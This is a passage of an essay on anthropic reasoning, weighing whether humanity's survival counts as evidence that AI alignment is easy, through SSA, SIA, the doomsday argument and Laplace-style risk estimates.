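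So "if P is 1/2, expect 1/11" does not imply "if you see 1/11, believe 1/2". The first statement is about what survivors should expect to find if they already know the eruption rate. To reach the second, they must also ask how likely a world with that rate was to have any survivors. Thomas compares the mistake to base-rate neglect, which is interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is. Suppose a test comes back negative for everyone without a disease and for only 1% of people who have it. A negative result is strong evidence of health, but if a doctor was 99.9% sure beforehand that the patient was ill, the patient is still about 91% likely to be ill. Someone who looks only at the eruption record similarly ignores the evidence they already had from surviving.

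### A coin, a dog and a Martian

Thomas gets from the coin in the last row of the table to the volcano in two steps, changing one thing in each. This addresses the worry that the coin is a bad comparison because it was harmless.

In the first stage, Jacob tosses a coin to find out how biased it is. Each time his dog, Gemma, sees heads, there is a known chance that she barks. Heads stands for an eruption, and a bark for a fatal one. Suppose the chance of a bark is 90% for each head, Jacob gets one head in eleven tosses, and Gemma stays quiet. Given one head, the chance of her silence was 10% whatever the coin's bias, so taking it into account multiplies both of the coin's probabilities in the table by 0.1 and leaves their ratio at 72 to 1. The silence would be evidence that heads are rare if Jacob had not counted the heads, but once he has, he learns nothing more about the coin from it.

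Gemma's bark doesn't kill anyone, so the second stage brings back the danger but keeps the observer safe from it. Jill lives on Mars, where there are no eruptions, and studies the Earth's history to estimate P. She could have discovered that an eruption had killed everyone on Earth. Instead, she finds that people have lived there for many generations, with eruptions at a certain frequency and none of them fatal. She has no reason to treat this record differently from Jacob's coin tosses, and should conclude that P is close to the observed frequency.

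Jack lives on Earth at the same time, and could not have discovered a fatal eruption in his past. Thomas asks what Jill knows about eruptions that Jack does not. They both know how the eruptions work and how many there have been. They also both know that Jack and Jill exist, and that Jack belongs to a certain generation of Earthlings. Their knowledge differs only in that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill". This difference matters only if being Jack instead of Jill is more probable on some values of P than on others. But whatever P is, their shared evidence leaves the same two possibilities, being Jack or being Jill, and it is natural to treat them as equally likely.

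A defender of the shadow might say that Jack, unlike Jill, did not need to look at the Earth's history, because his existence already guaranteed that no eruption was fatal. Thomas answers that Jack could not have known this before he knew anything about himself. For all he knew then, he might have been Jill. He learns that the Earth had no fatal eruption the same way Jill does, by combining what he knows about eruptions with the fact that there are still people on Earth.

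This comparison moves the argument from what someone could have observed to what they did observe. Two people with the same relevant evidence should draw the same conclusion, even if one of them would have died had the evidence been different. The claim that Jill herself can reason as Jacob does is the step most open to dispute, because it assumes that people should match their expectations to known chances even when those chances affect how many observers exist.

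Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, reaches a similar position by a different argument. He argues that this kind of reasoning about selection applies to any set of things that may have been filtered, and that observers have no special place in it. The dog example fits this view well, because her silence filters Jacob's coin tosses and she has no effect on whether Jacob exists.

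### When every event is fatal

Survivors may find an eruption in their past if Q is 0.1, but not if Q is zero, which is the case that resembles extinction by AI. In that case, survivors are certain to find no eruptions, whatever the value of P.

That is true, and it makes the likelihood ratio in the second row of the table 1, but it doesn't change the first row. If every eruption is fatal and P is 1/2, the chance of surviving eleven periods is one in 2,048. If P is 1/11, it is 35%. Being alive therefore favours 1/11 over 1/2 by about 718 to 1, just as eleven tails in a row would if those were the two possible chances of a coin landing heads.

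Survivors should still not read their record as proof that P is zero. Thomas agrees that zero is probably an underestimate, because no rate can be lower. The same would be true of putting the chance of heads at zero after a coin had landed tails a thousand times. A commenter called trammell gave a similar example about rain on the Effective Altruism Forum. Someone who has never seen rain in a place, and so puts its chance at zero, has probably set it too low, but they should still think rain less likely the longer the dry spell lasts. On this reading, Ćirković and colleagues noticed something correct about rare events but wrongly attributed it to the fact that the events kill observers.

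Bostrom's fishing net, which could not catch anything shorter than 20 cm, seems to support the opposite view. Thomas discusses a similar net with six-inch holes, whose owner, Sarah, has caught only big fish. Since she knows the holes are big, her catch gives her no evidence about whether the pond has small fish. The size of the holes gives her no evidence either, but only because we assume that whoever made the net knew nothing about this pond. If Sarah knew instead that someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the big holes would be good evidence that there were no small ones. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, but she has evidence about small fish only in the second.

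Survival is like the second net. Somebody must be alive to observe anything, and whether anybody is alive depends on how deadly the hazard was. The size of the holes in the ordinary net did not depend on the fish.

Suppose a hospital has two surgeons, one who loses half of all patients and one who loses 1%. Each morning they toss a coin to decide which of them will perform every operation that day. A patient goes under anaesthetic without knowing the result, and wakes up. Although the patient could not have observed their own death, they should still put the probability that they had the safer surgeon at 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.5), or about 66%. A nurse who sat beside the bed throughout, and could have seen the patient die, would reach the same figure.

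The patient's reasoning can affect later decisions. Suppose everyone needs a second operation, and those who wake from the first can keep their surgeon or switch to the other one. Of every 1,000 patients who have the first operation, an average of 615 will survive both if everyone who wakes keeps the same surgeon, but only 495 will if they all switch. Patients who thought they had learned nothing from waking up would see no reason to prefer either plan.

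In the case of AI, the Martian takes the place of the nurse. Suppose she thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and puts e, the chance that a system able to kill everyone has already run, at 0.5. On the earlier figures, seeing that we are alive lowers her probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 36.1%. If Thomas is right, a person on Earth with the same information should make the same update. If the shadow removed all the evidence that survival provides, that person would stay at 50%.

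The choice between these views makes very little difference for now. With e at 0.02, a reasonable figure for late 2026, the Martian ends at 49.6% and a believer in the shadow stays at 50%. They would disagree seriously only after much more exposure. With e at 0.9, the Martian would be at 16.6%, while the believer would still be at 50% unless something other than survival had changed their mind.

### Survivors chosen because they survived

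People often compare the anthropic shadow with survivorship bias, the mistake of treating those who survived a danger as typical of everyone who faced it. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord describes the shadow as leading to a form of this bias. The comparison holds only if the survivors entered the sample in the right way.

Thomas gives the example of David, who seeks out ten people aged 100 who follow a Mediterranean diet. None of them has ever had a fatal heart attack, but we learn almost nothing about the diet from this, because David only looked for people who had reached 100. He would presumably have found ten of them even if the diet killed most of those who tried it. If he had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random and followed them, and all ten had reached 100, that would be impressive evidence for the diet. Both studies end with ten healthy people aged 100, and nobody in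 either group could have reported their own fatal heart attack. But in the second study, any deaths would have shown up as missing members of the group.

Thomas cautions that neither study exactly matches Jack's position, so he relies on Jill instead of the analogy. For AI the second study seems closer, because nobody chose the Earth for having survived AI. Most people alive in December 2026 were also alive before anyone trained a large language model, and some of them wrote down what they expected to happen. When Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bryan Caplan bet in 2017 on whether the world would end by 2030, they fixed the planet and the period in advance. Their forecasts would have been just as good or bad if everyone had died, although only an observer from outside the Earth could have compared them.

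Jill's case would still be like David's first study if she had scanned a thousand planets that developed AI, discarded every one where it had killed the inhabitants, and picked the Earth from the rest. She could then learn nothing from the Earth's survival about how hard alignment is, because she would have picked a living planet however hard it was. To learn that, she would need to know how many planets she had discarded.

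### Two hundred thousand years of human survival

The dispute over selection has also affected an estimate based on real data. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) set out to estimate how likely humanity is to die out from natural causes in any given year. Nobody has a complete list of natural dangers, so they worked from how long *Homo sapiens* has survived, which is at least 200,000 years based on fossil evidence.

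They assumed a constant yearly extinction rate, μ. The chance that a species lasts t years is then e^(−μt), where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not the chance of exposure. The chance of lasting 200,000 years is a little under one in a million at a rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵ (about one in 14,000 per year), and 99.8% at a rate of 10⁻⁸. Our survival therefore favours the lower rate over the higher one by about a million to one. They concluded that the yearly chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000.

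They worried, however, that a selection effect might make this record look safer than it should. A species can date its fossils and ask the question only after it has developed language, writing and science, which may take a long time. If so, everyone who asks will find a long history behind them, even if extinction is common and most species never get that far. To allow for this, they adjusted the calculation to assume that humanity would survive until it produced such observers, and tried four models of how long that takes.

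In the first, observers appear through a single chance step, such as a mutation that makes language possible. Even if that step would typically take billions of years, the adjustment less than doubles the upper bounds on the extinction rate. This is because where extinction comes quickly, the few species that produce scientists must have done so quickly. Suppose extinction typically takes 1,000 years and science typically takes a million. The species that reach science before dying out will on average do so after about 1,000 years, so their scientists will find a short history, unlike the long one that ours found.

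The result changes if science takes a fixed length of time to develop. If every species needs exactly 200,000 years, no scientist can find a shorter record of survival, and under the adjusted calculation, surviving that long provides no information about the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought this model implausible because some communities developed much faster than others. Evidence of artwork and advanced tools in parts of Africa dates back as far as 164,000 years, but they became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

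According to Thomas, they did not need to show that the model was implausible, because even a fixed delay leaves the evidence intact. Their adjusted calculation treats the appearance of observers as background, and asks what the length of the record adds to it. But if observers take 200,000 years to appear, then their appearance is itself evidence of 200,000 years without extinction. The full evidence is that humanity has lasted this long and has produced observers by now. Its probability is

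P(lasted 200,000 years) × P(observers by now, given that humanity lasted)

The second factor depends on how quickly language and science develop. It is the same whether the natural extinction rate is high or low, so it cancels when we compare the two rates. Properly including the selection effect therefore leaves the ratio at about a million to one, the same as without it.

Thomas makes the same correction to the argument about vacuum decay. Tegmark and Bostrom took the existence of observers as given and used only the Earth's late formation as evidence. If we also count as evidence that this region of space has lasted 13.7 billion years, the lower bound on the average time before a disaster rises from 2.5 billion years to about 4.5 billion, using the same 5% threshold. On this view, Tegmark and Bostrom discarded good evidence in trying to avoid bias, which made the universe look more dangerous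 than their model implied.

Some evidence also does not depend on accepting this logic. If selection had hidden a high natural extinction rate from us, we might expect to see that rate in species whose survival was not necessary for our own. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared their bound with the fossil record of other mammals. The highest typical rate they report is 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence, about one fortieth of their most cautious bound for humans. *Homo erectus*, a relative of modern humans, lasted more than 1.7 million years. These records fit the simple estimate and show no sign of a hidden danger.

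This estimate is not evidence that AI is safe. It applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, and humans were not exposed to AI for almost all of those 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues name artificial general intelligence among the future technologies whose risks people should be slow to dismiss.

### If there are many planets

Rose presented the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in a 2024 post, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. There, the blogger Scott Alexander raised an objection from fine-tuning, the apparent coincidence that conditions here are just right for life. Suppose 99.9% of planets cannot support life. It is no surprise that we live on one that can, because we could not have lived on any of the others. Anyone who concluded from the Earth that most planets are habitable would be badly wrong. The need for observers therefore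 distorts our estimates of how common the conditions for life are. Alexander asked why it should not also distort our estimates of how common the causes of death are.

The commenter trammell replied that the two cases are consistent. We cannot infer from the Earth's long history that other planets are hospitable, but the longer that history gets, the better our evidence that this planet is hospitable and that we haven't just been lucky on a hostile one. The shadow argument denies that a longer history improves our evidence about this planet, and nothing about fine-tuning supports that denial.

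This is a good answer for volcanoes, because eruptions can be rare on Earth and common on another planet. It is less complete for AI. If alignment is hard because of what intelligence and training are like, it is presumably hard everywhere. A claim about alignment difficulty is then a claim about all planets, the kind Alexander warns against with his example.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, give this worry a precise form, although their subject is life in the universe and not AI or the shadow. Suppose there are N places where observers might arise, each with the same small chance p of producing them. They argue that the evidence in one's own existence is proportional to the chance that at least one place produces observers:

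1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With a million places, the probability that at least one has observers is close to 1 for any p well above one in a million. Our existence therefore rules out only values of p so low that the universe would probably have been empty. Bostrom made the same point about the evolution of intelligent life.

If the same formula applied to survival, the evidence about AI would disappear. With e at 0.5 again, each civilisation has a 55% chance of being alive if alignment is hard. If ten civilisations face the same danger independently, the chance that at least one is alive is 99.97%. Somebody would almost certainly be around to notice their survival whether alignment was hard or easy, so the likelihood ratio would be practically 1. This is the strongest argument for the shadow. It assumes only that there are other civilisations and that our evidence is "somebody survived", and it doesn't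 depend on a mistake about base rates.

That premise is wrong for people who were already here before the danger arrived. In the hospital example, suppose the surgeon on duty operates on a thousand patients in one day. About 500 will wake if it is the dangerous surgeon and about 990 if it is the safe one, so it is practically certain that somebody will wake. Yet each patient who wakes should still put the probability of the safe surgeon at 66%. Each has learned that a particular person who went under that morning woke up, not just that somebody did, and the other patients make no difference to that calculation.

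Fine-tuning is different from the operation because nobody existed before it was settled whether the Earth would be habitable, so no particular person's survival was in doubt. Brewer and colleagues also treat the two situations differently. Their formula is about whether observers arise at all, but when they imagine a woman called Alice living through a worldwide calamity, they say that her survival would be some evidence that a large proportion of humanity survived.

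People born after the danger begins are a harder case, since they were not alive beforehand. A child born in 2040 would not exist if AI had killed everyone by then. But her mother might have been following AI since 2015, and could tell her everything she had seen. It would be strange if the mother could treat humanity's survival as evidence that alignment is easy but the daughter, knowing the same facts, could not. The case is like that of Jack and Jill, with the mother in Jill's place.

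Alexander ended with a weaker claim, that a shadow might exist if there are many planets and one accepts odd choices of reference class. The class that would produce a shadow includes only observers at the same stage of history as ourselves. In the hospital example, this would mean comparing oneself only with patients who had already woken up. Trammell doubted that anyone had ever defended such a rule. Lukas Finnveden at first found a small shadow in an example with two planets, but later accepted Trammell's explanation that it was a different effect. He called the reference class needed for a real shadow "pretty wild".

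## Does the choice between SSA and SIA change the answer?

Survival counts as evidence of safety under SIA, because SIA gives more weight to worlds with more observers, and a world where people survive a danger has more of them than one where they die. The researcher Jessica Taylor worked through an example and found that SSA doesn't support the anthropic shadow either. She had assumed that it would, at least in a universe with a single inhabited world. SSA might seem more compatible than SIA with the idea that survivors learn nothing, because it gives no extra weight to worlds with more observers.

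### The Cold War under both rules

Suppose that only one world has intelligent life, and that a cold war there would have a 99% chance of causing extinction if the world's latent nuclear risk is high and a 10% chance if it is low. High and low risk are equally likely, and in either case a cold war has a 50% chance of happening. One billion people live before the time when a cold war might happen, and another billion live after it unless everyone has died.

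| World | Starting probability | People who ever live | Probability under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, cold war, extinction | 24.75% | 1 billion | 14.3% |
| High risk, cold war, survival | 0.25% | 2 billion | 0.3% |
| Low risk, cold war, extinction | 2.5% | 1 billion | 1.4% |
| Low risk, cold war, survival | 22.5% | 2 billion | 26.0% |
| High risk, no cold war | 25% | 2 billion | 28.9% |
| Low risk, no cold war | 25% | 2 billion | 28.9% |

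Under SSA, someone in one of these worlds who does not yet know when they live keeps the starting probabilities, so their probability of high risk is 50%. Under SIA, they multiply each starting probability by the number of people in that world and rescale the results to add up to 100%, which gives the last column. Their probability of high risk is then 43.6%, which is lower because the worlds that end in extinction have half as many people, and most of those worlds are high-risk.

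Now the person learns that a cold war has happened and that they live after it. Only the two worlds with a cold war and survivors are still possible. Under SSA the high-risk one starts at 0.25% and the low-risk one at 22.5%, and half the people in each live after the war, so the ratio stays at 1 to 90. The ratio is also 1 to 90 under SIA, so both rules give high risk a probability of 1.1%. Somebody who stays at 50% because they could not have observed extinction is following neither rule.

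The formulas in Carlsmith's thesis show why the rules agree. Let n be the number of people in a world who have your evidence, and r the number in your reference class. Then each world gets a weight:

SIA: starting probability × n

SSA: starting probability × n ÷ r

SSA and SIA differ only in that SSA divides by r, the number of observers in the reference class. Dividing by the same r in every world that fits your evidence doesn't change the odds, so SSA and SIA can disagree only when r differs between those worlds. In Taylor's example, both remaining worlds have two billion people. If five billion people lived after the war instead of one billion, both would have six billion, and the odds would still be 90 to 1.

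The same holds for AI if humanity's total population would be the same whether alignment is hard or easy, given that we are alive today. SSA and SIA then give the same results as the earlier calculations that ignored anthropics.

### A universe with many civilisations

An anthropic shadow is more likely to exist if the universe is so large that some civilisations survive whether the risk is high or low. Suppose there are 100 planets, each with a billion people before the danger and, if it survives, another billion afterwards. The risk is the same for all of them, as it presumably would be with alignment. One planet survives if the risk is high, and 90 survive if it is low.

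| Rule | After the danger, if risk is high | After the danger, if risk is low | Odds for low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1 billion people | 90 billion people | 90 to 1 |
| SSA over everyone | 1/101 of the class | 90/190 of the class | 48 to 1 |
| SSA over people who live after the danger | All of the class | All of the class | 1 to 1 |

The anthropic shadow returns in full with the last reference class. Everyone in that class lives after the danger, whatever the risk was, so you learn nothing about the risk from finding yourself there.

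The drop from 90 to 48 comes from what SSA implies before the danger, not from a partial shadow. If the risk is high, 100 in every 101 people live before the danger, compared with 100 in every 190 if the risk is low. A follower of SSA who knows only that they live before the danger should therefore already give odds of 1.9 to 1 for high risk. Surviving moves them to 48 to 1 for low risk, a change by a factor of 90. They learn as much from surviving as a follower of SIA does, but they started with higher odds of high risk. This is the effect trammell identified in Lukas Finnveden's example with two planets.

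In the forum discussion of Thomas's paper, Finnveden described two situations in which even this gap closes. One is a universe that mixes dangerous planets with safe ones, so that the danger on our planet is almost no evidence about the total number of observers. This wouldn't close the gap for alignment if alignment is equally hard everywhere. The other is a universe with a large background population that belongs to the reference class and never faces the danger. If we add 10,000 billion such people to the example, SSA over everyone gives 89 to 1 for low risk, almost the same as SIA.

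He also noted that Jill, the Martian, is in the same position as Jack on Earth, provided that they use the same reference class and it treats them alike. If SSA makes Jack more pessimistic than SIA would, it does the same to Jill, even though she was never in danger. So the remaining disagreement between SSA and SIA doesn't depend on whether an observer could have died.

### What the narrow class costs

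A defender of the anthropic shadow needs both the large universe and the narrow reference class. In Taylor's single-world case, restricting the class to people who live after the war leaves the odds at 90 to 1, because possible worlds that ended in extinction have nobody in the class and are excluded.

Even in a large universe, the narrow class has a serious drawback. Someone who counts only people who live after this danger will presumably do the same for the next one, and so will learn nothing from surviving that either. Suppose the same danger returns ten times, in a universe with so many planets that some survive all ten whether the risk is low or high. About 35% of planets survive if the risk is low, and one in 100 billion billion if it is high. Someone on a surviving planet who uses the narrow class would still put the probability of high risk at 50% and their chance of surviving an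 eleventh danger at 45.5%.

Their opinions before and after a danger would also conflict. Beforehand, they think high and low risk are equally likely, and calculate that if they survive, the odds will be 90 to 1 for low risk. After surviving, they give even odds. Suppose someone offers them a bet that pays £10 if the risk is low, costs them £100 if it is high, and is void if they die. Before the danger, the bet is worth £4 to them on average (0.45 × £10 − 0.005 × £100), so they accept. After surviving, they would pay up to £45 to cancel it, although they have learned only that they survived, which they had already taken into account when they accepted.

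A class that contains only people with exactly your evidence has a similar fault. In the earlier jacket example, if the class contained only people in red jackets, seeing that your own jacket was red would leave the probability of heads at 1/2 instead of lowering it to 1/11. Carlsmith explains that Bostrom wanted a wider class partly to protect ordinary science. In a big enough universe, someone makes every possible observation, including the mistaken ones. Scientists can therefore learn from a measurement only by favouring theories on which a larger share of observers would get that result, but under every theory, everyone in the narrowest class gets it.

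One commenter on Taylor's argument proposed using people who think about anthropics as the class, which sounds less contrived. Most of them have lived since the 1990s, after the Cold War, so this class would restore much of the shadow for nuclear risk. It would restore less of it for AI, because the class includes many people who wrote about anthropics and dangerous AI well before anyone had built a system that could plausibly threaten humanity.

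### A short future and a long one

For the wider reference classes, past survival is evidence under SSA just as it is under SIA. The two rules differ in how they treat possible future observers, as trammell's calculation shows. He supposed that the yearly risk of extinction was equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10, and that one observer lived in each year. For an observer alive in year two, both rules put the probability that the risk is 1/2 at 36% if the world must end after that year. If it could last for a third year, SIA still gives 36% but SSA gives 40%. SSA gives a higher figure because a lower risk makes a third observer more likely, which reduces the chance of being the one in year two.

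If hard alignment means that humanity will die out soon, then it also means that few people will ever live. Under SSA, this makes our early place in history evidence that alignment is hard. This is a version of the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie developed from an idea of the physicist Brandon Carter.

About 110 billion people have been born so far. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy before we update. Suppose also that, given that humanity is alive today, 130 billion people will ever live if alignment is hard and 1,300 billion if it is easy. If everyone is numbered in order of birth, then under SSA your chance of having any particular number near 110 billion is 1 in 130 billion if alignment is hard and 1 in 1,300 billion if it is easy. Your number is therefore 10 times as likely if alignment is hard, which raises the probability of hard alignment from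 50% to 91%.

SIA cancels this shift. Before you consider your birth number, SIA gives the easy hypothesis ten times the weight, because that hypothesis implies ten times as many people. Your early number then favours the hard hypothesis by 10 to 1, and the odds return to even. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum (2000) defends the underlying idea, which he credits to Dennis Dieks, that you are more likely to exist at all if your species lasts a long time.

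The doomsday shift easily outweighs the evidence from our survival so far. Starting from a 50% probability that alignment is hard, this table gives the probability after including both.

| Rule and assumptions | e = 0.02 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SIA, whatever the length of the future | 49.6% | 36.1% |
| SSA over all humans, same total population either way | 49.6% | 36.1% |
| SSA over all humans, 130 billion if hard and 1,300 billion if easy | 90.8% | 84.9% |
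| SSA over people who live after the danger, in a universe with many civilisations | 50% | 50% |

The assumed populations exaggerate the contrast by making the length of the future depend entirely on alignment. Suppose instead that humanity has a 10% chance of the long future if alignment is hard and a 95% chance if it is easy. The doomsday shift is then about 6.3 to 1, which raises the probability of hard alignment from 50% to 86%. A larger future population would strengthen the argument. In Carlsmith's example, someone gives a 10% chance to a history with 200 billion humans and a 90% chance to one with 200 trillion. SSA raises the probability of the shorter history to 99.1%.

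SSA's result also depends on who counts as an observer. Suppose that hard alignment leads to an AI that kills everyone and then creates 13,000 billion conscious minds. If the reference class includes these minds, it is ten times as large under the hard hypothesis as under the easy one, and SSA now favours the easy hypothesis by about 10 to 1. Anyone who wants a definite answer from SSA must therefore decide whether they could in some sense have been one of these machines. SIA gives the same answer either way, because none of those minds would be in the position of a human in 2026.

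Even if the doomsday argument works, the evidence for the hard hypothesis is that we live early, not that we have survived. People already knew that we live early before there was any AI to survive.

### Royal flushes and presumptuous philosophers

The main objection to SSA is that it makes people far too confident about some things, including the results of fair coin tosses. In one of Carlsmith's cases, you are the only person alive, and God is about to toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, he will create a million more people, all wearing different jackets from yours. If those people are in your reference class, SSA makes you 99.9999% confident that the coin will land tails, because if it lands heads, you had only about a one in a million chance of being the person with your jacket.

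*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024) defends SIA with more cases like this. In one, a gigantic number of people will live in the future unless the next 100 hands in a poker game are all royal flushes. If the number of people is large enough, anyone who accepts the doomsday argument should expect the royal flushes. In a less fanciful case, a device will destroy the world only if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up as 47. If a hundred times as many people will ever live if the world survives, SSA raises the probability of 47 from 2% to 67%, even though the random number generator is fair.

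In Bostrom's own example, Adam and Eve firmly intend to have a child, and through it billions of descendants, unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. If the chance of a deer is one in ten thousand and the descendants would make the total population a billion times larger, SSA gives odds of about 100,000 to 1 that the deer will appear. Bostrom accepts that Adam should expect the deer, but denies that Adam's intention would cause it to come. He says that people in unusual circumstances will sometimes reason correctly and still be misled. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* replies that a good theory of probability should tell Adam what is reasonable for him to expect, and that expecting a deer is plainly unreasonable.

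A follower of SSA could avoid these results by limiting the reference class to everyone who has lived up to now. This would block the doomsday argument without bringing back the shadow. For AI, it would give the same answers as SIA in a universe with one civilisation. But it is hard to justify counting people born last year but not people born next year. Carlsmith considers it objectionably ad hoc to choose a class because it avoids the doomsday argument.

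SIA has a famous problem of its own, which Bostrom called the presumptuous philosopher. Suppose physicists are left with two theories, one implying that the universe contains a trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion. The evidence is evenly balanced, and the physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Even if they ran the experiment and the results favoured the smaller universe by a million to one, the philosopher should still bet on the larger one at odds of a million to one.

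Many philosophers regard this as a decisive objection. Carlsmith agrees that it is a very bad result, but argues that SSA leads to similar confidence. Suppose that both theories place the Earth at the centre of a finite sphere of space, and the larger sphere has more observers away from the centre. We know that we are at the centre, so under SIA the extra observers make no difference, and the experiment decides between the theories. Under SSA, if those observers are in our reference class, we should be nearly certain that the universe is the smaller one before anyone runs the experiment. Carlsmith thinks near certainty about a coin that nobody has tossed is worse than near certainty about cosmology, so he prefers SIA. He admits that SIA has serious trouble with infinite universes, where the numbers of observers it compares may both be infinite, though SSA has trouble with them too.

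SIA's presumption does little to distort what we infer from our survival. Under SIA we count only people who could be us, so the huge populations of the distant future don't affect the result. Suppose the number of planets that reach our stage of history does not depend on how hard alignment is. Then easy alignment means more people in our position only because more of those planets are still alive, which is the ordinary evidence from survival. SIA could matter more when we ask how many other civilisations there are, as we do when considering the absence of alien AI.

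### Matching beliefs to chances

You can reject the doomsday argument without treating your own existence as evidence. The argument about Jack and Jill assumed that people should match their expectations to known chances even if those chances affect how many observers exist. Thomas had already defended this assumption in *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021). He starts from the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, which is roughly that if you know the chance of an event, your credence in it (the probability you give it) should usually equal that chance. If you know a coin is fair and have not seen it land, your credence in heads should be 1/2.

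Thomas asks what you need to know about yourself before the principle applies. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that humanity dies out early, after 100 billion people, and a 1/2 chance that it lasts until there have been 100 quadrillion. Learning that you are the 70 billionth person moves the odds towards early extinction by a factor of a million, so your credence in early extinction can be 1/2 before you learn this or afterwards, but not both. Someone who accepts SSA and includes everyone in the reference class starts at 1/2 and ends up almost certain of early extinction. Thomas thinks 1/2 is the right credence after you learn your position.

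Thomas's reason is that when people use chances in ordinary life, they already know who they are and roughly when they live. Nobody has ever known all about the world but nothing about their own place in it. His view implies that someone in that state should be a million times more confident in the long future than in the short one. He accepts this, saying that in such bizarre states we should "let the chips fall where they may". In his 2024 paper he adds that it would be unfortunate if we had to work out how the result of a coin toss would affect the number of people before we could use its known chance.

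Thomas derives a general rule from this principle. The probability that you have some feature, given what you know about yourself, is the expected number of people who have that feature and fit what you know, divided by the expected number who fit what you know. In Taylor's example, you know that you live after a cold war. The expected number of such people is 2.5 million in high-risk worlds (0.25% of a billion) and 225 million in low-risk ones (22.5% of a billion). The probability that you live in a high-risk world is therefore 2.5 ÷ 227.5, or 1.1%, the same as under SSA and SIA.

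In cases like this, Thomas's rule gives the same numbers as SIA, but he thinks the usual argument for SIA is shaky. That argument treats "I exist" as a discovery that is more likely to be true in a crowded world. But you might be entitled to take your own existence for granted, in which case it can't be evidence of anything. His rule also doesn't need a special reference class, so nobody has to decide whether future people or conscious machines belong in one.

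The chance of surviving a dangerous system might be a known chance, like that of a coin toss, but the 50% we started with for alignment being hard is only a judgment about which hypothesis is more plausible. Thomas argues that the doomsday argument fails if people make such judgments while taking for granted that they know their place in the world. That seems to describe opinions about alignment. Researchers who say that alignment is as likely to be hard as easy have always known that they live early in human history, so they are not reporting what they would think if they had no idea which century they lived in.

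Thomas's view still has a difficulty with very large universes. If there are exact copies of you and your surroundings elsewhere, you cannot tell from your evidence which one you are. His rule then favours hypotheses that imply more copies, much as SIA does. Thomas accepts this, and points out that it does not change the probabilities of ordinary coin tosses as long as the result does not affect the expected number of copies. Alignment difficulty does affect that number, because fewer copies of our civilisation would be alive in 2026 if alignment were hard, but this is the same evidence we already have from survival.

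This seems the best position on survival, because it keeps our ordinary use of chances and needs no reference class. It supports the figures we already had. But if you are less sure and give a 10% chance to SSA over all humans, with the populations assumed above, and 90% to SIA or Thomas's view, averaging the answers for e = 0.02 with these weights puts the probability of hard alignment at about 54%. The 10% chance that the doomsday argument is sound raises the probability by about four percentage points, while the evidence from our survival so far lowers it by less than half a point. Carlsmith warns that the right way to combine anthropic theories may be more complicated than simple averaging.

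## How far a clean record lowers the risk of the next system

If survival counts as ordinary evidence, it should also help us estimate the risk of the next AI system. The usual method is to treat each past system as a trial and base the estimate on how many trials ended without a catastrophe. Engineers and drug regulators routinely make forecasts this way.

### Forty systems and no catastrophe

Suppose developers have released 40 advanced AI systems and none has killed everyone. Suppose also that each had the same unknown chance p of doing so, independently of the others. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)⁴⁰, which is 5% when p is 7.2% and lower when p is higher. Statisticians therefore call 7.2% the 95% upper limit on p. For n trials without an event, the limit is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three.

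Drug companies use the rule of three when a trial does not show a side effect they were looking for. If 1,500 patients take a painkiller and none has the side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that failing to observe a harm does not show that a drug is free of it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. Nobody would overlook human extinction, but the length of time we have observed an AI system matters, because a dangerous one might not act straight away.

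The rule of three gives an upper limit on the risk. To forecast the risk of the next system, people often use the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. It first assumes that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n trials with s events, the chance of an event in the next trial is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). With 40 systems and no catastrophe, this is 1/42, or 2.4%.

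To look further ahead, we multiply the chances of surviving each system in turn:

41/42 × 42/43 × … × 80/81 = 41/81

After 40 safe systems, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 40/81, or about 49%, of at least one catastrophe in the next 40.

These numbers depend heavily on the starting assumption. Before any system had run, Laplace's rule would have given a 50% chance that the first one would kill everyone, which few people believed. Laplace knew that the rule applies only when someone knows nothing else about the subject. He used it to calculate the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow, then added that anyone who understood what causes the days and seasons should be far more confident.

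The table shows what three people should believe after the same 40 safe systems.

| Belief before any system ran | Risk from the next system | Risk of at least one catastrophe in the next 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Every risk from 0 to 100% is equally likely (Laplace) | 2.4% | 49% |
| 50% chance of no risk, otherwise as for Laplace | 0.06% | 1.2% |
| 50% chance of no risk, otherwise a risk of 2.2% per system | 0.6% | 17% |

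The last two people started out equally confident that AI was harmless, but their forecasts for the next 40 systems differ by a factor of more than ten. Most of the risks that Laplace considered were very high, and 40 safe systems rule those out. A risk of 2.2% is much harder to rule out, because it would produce a clean record 41% of the time.

For this reason, *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that treating all risks as equally likely can make an assessment dangerously optimistic. It instead uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, such as a 50% chance that a system has no faults, and assume the worst about everything else. The 2.2% in the last row is the worst case for the next 40 systems.

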